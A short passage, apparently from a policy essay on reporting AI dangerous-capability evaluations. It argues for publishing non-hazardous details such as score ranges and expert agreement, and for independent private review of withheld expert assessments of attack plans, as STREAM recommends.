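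Many of the missing details would not help an attacker. Ho and Berg give the range of possible scores as an example. The same is true of how many experts took part, how often they agreed, and what result would have changed the decision. If developers published these details, readers could judge the reasoning without seeing the questions.

Expert reviews of attack plans are harder for outsiders to check. An outsider would need to know which gaps the experts found in a plan and why they thought those gaps would make it fail. Publishing the full list would show an attacker what to fix, and redacting the hazardous parts would leave little to check. The best available solution is for an independent body to review the withheld material, as STREAM recommends. As developers rely more on experts and less on benchmarks, more of their evidence will need this kind of private review.
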